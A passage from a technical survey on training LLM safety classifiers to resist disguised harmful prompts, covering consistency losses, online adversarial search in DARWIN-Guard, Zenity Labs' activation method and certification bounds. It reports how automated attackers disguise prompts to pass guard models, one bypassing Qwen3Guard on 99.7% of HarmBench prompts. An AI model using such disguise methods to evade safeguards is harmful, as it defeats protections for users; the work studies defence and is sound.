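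An experiment by Bao and colleagues gives some idea of how much consistency matters in practice. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from each of the other nine digits, with an attack size of 0.1. Averaged over the nine tasks, the adversarial error was 10.3% for a shifted ramp loss, 11.4% for hinge loss, 13.0% for a shifted sigmoid and 28.6% for logistic loss. This order does not follow the theory, because hinge loss did better than the shifted sigmoid even though it fails the theory's test in general and the shifted sigmoid passes. The ramp loss had a shift of 0.5, although the corrected theory calls for a shift between 0.9 and 1.1 at this attack size. Logistic loss did much worse than the rest, but the theory assumes weights of a fixed length, and ordinary logistic regression can lengthen them.

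These theorems assume conditions far from those of a real guard model. They assume unlimited data and an attacker who always finds the worst input, and they define attacks by distance from the original input. Most also assume a classifier of unlimited capacity. Text is discrete, so Frank's result on smooth distributions does not apply to it directly. Developers of safety classifiers have more reason to worry about how well their search finds adversarial inputs than about whether the loss is convex.

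### Augmentation, search and consistency penalties

Augmentation needs fewer resources than other ways of training on disguised text. The developer applies a fixed list of transformations to the training examples, such as translation or changes of format, keeps their labels and trains with an ordinary loss, as Anthropic did for its constitutional classifiers. This minimises the average loss over the list, which is 0.830 in the example with three versions. The average gives a transformation that the classifier rarely gets wrong the same weight as one it always gets wrong. Augmentation also offers no direct protection against transformations missing from the list.

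Online search comes closer to the maximum. At each stage of training, the developer runs an attack against the current classifier and trains on the disguises that succeed. As the classifier learns to recognise one disguise, the search moves on to others. This requires many more runs of the classifier and the attacking model. The developer must also check every candidate, because a rewrite that no longer contains the harmful request would enter the training set with the wrong label.

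Augmentation and online search can both teach the classifier to treat a disguise as a sign of harm. If developers disguise only harmful prompts, the classifier can lower its loss by flagging unusual formats regardless of their content. Developers can prevent this by disguising benign prompts as well.

Consistency penalties compare the classifier's outputs for a text and its rewriting. (The name has nothing to do with consistent surrogates.) The approach goes back to TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced for images in 2019. It starts from the fact that adversarial error has two parts: the texts that the classifier gets wrong as written, and those that it gets right until the attacker changes them. Likelihood loss on the original text deals with the former, and a penalty on the change in output deals with the latter:

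$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{x'\in A(x)} D\bigl(p(x)\,\Vert\,p(x')\bigr).$$

$p(x)$ stands for the classifier's probabilities for the two labels, $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. If the classifier gives a harmful prompt a 90% probability of harm as written and 50% when disguised, the divergence is 0.368. If it gives both versions a 10% probability of harm, the divergence is zero, and only the likelihood term, which is 2.303, penalizes the mistake.

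The penalty doesn't use the label, so developers can apply it to unlabelled text, and wrong labels don't affect it. It also lets the classifier give every version of an ambiguous text a probability of 70%. But a classifier can reduce the penalty by becoming less certain about everything, and one that gives all texts the same score has no penalty. A large $\beta$ can therefore reduce accuracy on undisguised text. Bao and colleagues point out that the theory behind this method uses the ordinary guarantee for convex losses and leaves a term that developers have to approximate numerically.

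The closest evidence on safety classifiers comes from Pham and colleagues, who tried penalizing UniGuard for giving different verdicts on versions of the same case. The versions differed in format and were not attempts to deceive the classifier.

### DARWIN-Guard

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of online search on a guard model. The attacker has a library of strategies for disguising a prompt. The attacker adds new strategies from public sources, varies and combines existing ones, and chooses the next one based on what has failed so far. The library grew from 50 strategies to 200 during the project.

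The guard, DARWIN-Guard, starts from the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker disguises harmful prompts until the guard passes them and benign prompts until the guard flags them, with up to 20 attempts per prompt. If no attempt succeeds, the last one goes into the training set. Another language model removes disguises that have changed the request. The loss is plain cross-entropy on the disguised prompt $\tilde x$ and the original $x$:

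$$L = -\log p_y(\tilde x) - \log p_y(x).$$

The search stops at the first disguise that causes an error, even if a later one would have a higher loss, so it targets the adversarial error more directly than the adversarial loss. The second term keeps the guard accurate on ordinary prompts.

Each round uses only 500 examples, half of them disguised. Each half contains 25 harmful and 225 benign prompts, so the presence of a disguise doesn't help predict the label.

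Qi and colleagues compared several ways of producing training examples, using the same number of examples and budget for each. The table gives average recall over nine sets of harmful prompts.

| Guard | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, before training | 84.7% |
| Fixed training set from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| Online search, fixed library of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Online search, growing library | 95.0% |

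Training on disguised data alone brought almost half of the improvement. Attacking the current guard instead of using a fixed set added 2.9 points, and letting the library grow added another 2.5. The loss on every example was cross-entropy, so these gains come from the choice of inputs.

The gain over Qwen3Guard varies considerably across test sets. About two-fifths of the total gain comes from S-Eval, where recall rose from 52% to 90%. On HarmBench, where Qwen3Guard already caught 98.2%, recall rose by less than a percentage point.

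DARWIN-Guard passed nearly all the benign prompts in six sets of exam and common-sense questions, but these look nothing like attacks. On harder benign prompts, it passed 97.6% in XSTest and 80.0% in JBB-Behaviors, where the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. YuFeng-XGuard, the strongest competing guard, passed 94.0% and 59.0%. Qi and colleagues used the guards' written verdicts and did not set thresholds for equal false-alarm rates, so the results don't show recall at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

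Disguising benign prompts had a large effect. The table shows the share of benign prompts that each version of the guard flagged, calculated from the reported pass rates. PIQA is a set of everyday questions about physical objects.

| Training | PIQA | JBB-Behaviors, benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.2% | 20.0% |
| Benign prompts without disguises | 18.5% | 41.0% |
| No benign prompts | 41.8% | 75.0% |

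Recall, the share of attacks caught, rose in both reduced versions, so a developer who looked only at recall would have preferred the guard that blocks two-fifths of ordinary questions.

### Moving activations towards known attacks

*Moving The Decision Boundary of LLM Safety Classifiers*, by a security company's research team, Zenity Labs, applies a penalty to activations instead of verdicts. It builds on the team's earlier finding that rewording a prompt can move its activations a long way while barely changing its meaning. The distance the activations moved was a better predictor of whether the prompt would get past a classifier than their final position.

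The method, called Delta-sim, begins by running a classifier on a set of attacks and dividing them into those it catches and those it misses. Training then pulls the activations of the missed attacks towards those of the detected ones. Zenity Labs describes this in words. A simple loss that fits the description is

$$L = 1 - \cos\bigl(h(x),\, c\bigr),$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation vector of a missed attack and $c$ is the average vector of the detected attacks. The reasoning is that the classifier already has a way to represent malicious text, so it only needs to send more inputs there.

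In a test on LLMail-Inject, a collection of 208,095 attacks, Prompt Guard 2 detected about 30% before this training. Afterwards, it caught 1,826 (99.2%) of 1,841 attacks it had previously missed. These attacks came from the same collection as the training data, and the test is a vendor's evaluation of its own method.

On other datasets, the retrained model had the highest AUC of the models compared, but it gave very high scores to benign text. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a classifier from ProtectAI did better. Zenity Labs attributes this to poorly calibrated probabilities, but that can't be the whole explanation, because some benign texts must have ranked above many of the attacks.

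The false alarms may be due to the training data, which was all malicious. A loss such as the one above has no penalty for moving benign text, so the network can minimize it by moving every input towards the detected attacks. DARWIN-Guard's false alarms rose similarly when Qi and colleagues left out the benign prompts. An obvious next experiment would be to add a penalty for moving benign activations, or ordinary cross-entropy on benign text. Zenity Labs recommends the method for logging, triage and systems with human review, but considers it risky for automatic blocking.

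### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

High recall on a fixed test set is weak evidence that a classifier will stop an attacker who can keep trying. If a classifier catches 95% of disguised prompts and an attacker makes 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 95.4%. To hold that chance to 5%, the classifier would have to catch about 99.91% of attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since similar disguises tend to fail together, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than this calculation suggests.

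Qwen3Guard flagged 98.2% of the HarmBench prompts as written. But when the DARWIN attacker was allowed up to 60 queries per prompt, it found a disguise that the guard passed for 99.7% of them, after fewer than three queries on average. A language model checked that each disguise kept the harmful request, and with a different model as judge the figure was 99.2%. These rates only measure whether the guard passed the disguised prompts, and the protected model might still have refused to answer them.

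Training against such an attacker also helps the guard against disguises it has not seen. Qi and colleagues held out whole families of attacks from training, then used them to test guards saved at different stages. The share of attacks that got through fell from 54% for an early guard to 26% for the final one. With a library fixed at 50 strategies, the final guard still let through 49%. This is good evidence of generalisation, although the held-out attacks did not adapt to the guard.

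A model that resists one adaptive attacker may also still fail against another. Two earlier systems, LSA and MAGIC, trained language models against attackers that improved during training, but the DARWIN attacker succeeded against the released models in 92% to 100% of cases. DARWIN-Guard has so far been tested mainly against its own developers' attacks. A convincing test would use a new attacker built by an independent team, with the guard's threshold set for a low false-alarm rate before the attack begins.

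### What a formal guarantee covers

Red-teaming can only test attacks that somebody tries, so Kezins and colleagues looked for mathematical guarantees instead. They used ordinary cross-entropy to train three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Their proofs cover only the last step of each classifier, in which a linear layer and a sigmoid turn an activation vector into a probability of harm, and not the much larger network that produces the vector.

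They first collected the activation vectors of 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, which sets a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$ for each coordinate. The lowest score anywhere in the box is

$$s_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b.$$

We can write down the worst point directly, as in the linear case above. Suppose the weights are 2 and −1, there is no constant term, and the coordinates range from 1 to 3 and from 0 to 2. The lowest score is then $2 - 2 = 0$, at the point (1, 2), which gives a probability of 0.5. The classifier would flag every point in the box at a threshold of 0.48 but not at 0.6.

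Every box failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds that Kezins and colleagues tried. Several smaller boxes around clusters of texts also failed. This finding is less dramatic than it sounds, because some of the toxic texts used to build the boxes already had probabilities of harm between 0.002 and 0.070, far below either threshold, and a box that contains a missed example cannot pass. A box also includes combinations of coordinates that may not correspond to any text, and the method can't turn a failing point back into a prompt.

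Their other test replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the toxic texts' activations, and calculates how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. One of the two thresholds gives the best balance between recall and false alarms on a test set of 100 toxic and 100 benign texts, and the other, called pessimistic, is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts. The table also includes false alarms, calculated from the reported precision and recall.

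| Classifier | Threshold | Toxic distribution above threshold | Toxic texts caught | Benign texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| BERT, pessimistic | 0.13 | 100% | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic | 0.15 | 98% | 100 of 100 | 83 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 0.80 | 80% | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

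BERT's certified share rises from 55% to 100% without any change to the classifier, but its false alarm rate rises from 6% to 59%. Llama has a lower certified share than GPT-2, although it makes far fewer mistakes of both kinds. This may be partly because Llama's activations have too many dimensions for a full fit, so Kezins and colleagues used a simpler distribution that ignores correlations between coordinates.

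These percentages describe toxic texts drawn at random from the fitted distribution, but an attacker does not choose texts at random. A classifier that scores 98% of the distribution above its threshold can still fail every time against someone who knows how to produce texts in the other 2%. A threshold low enough to flag everything also gives a certified share of 100%, so the share means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.
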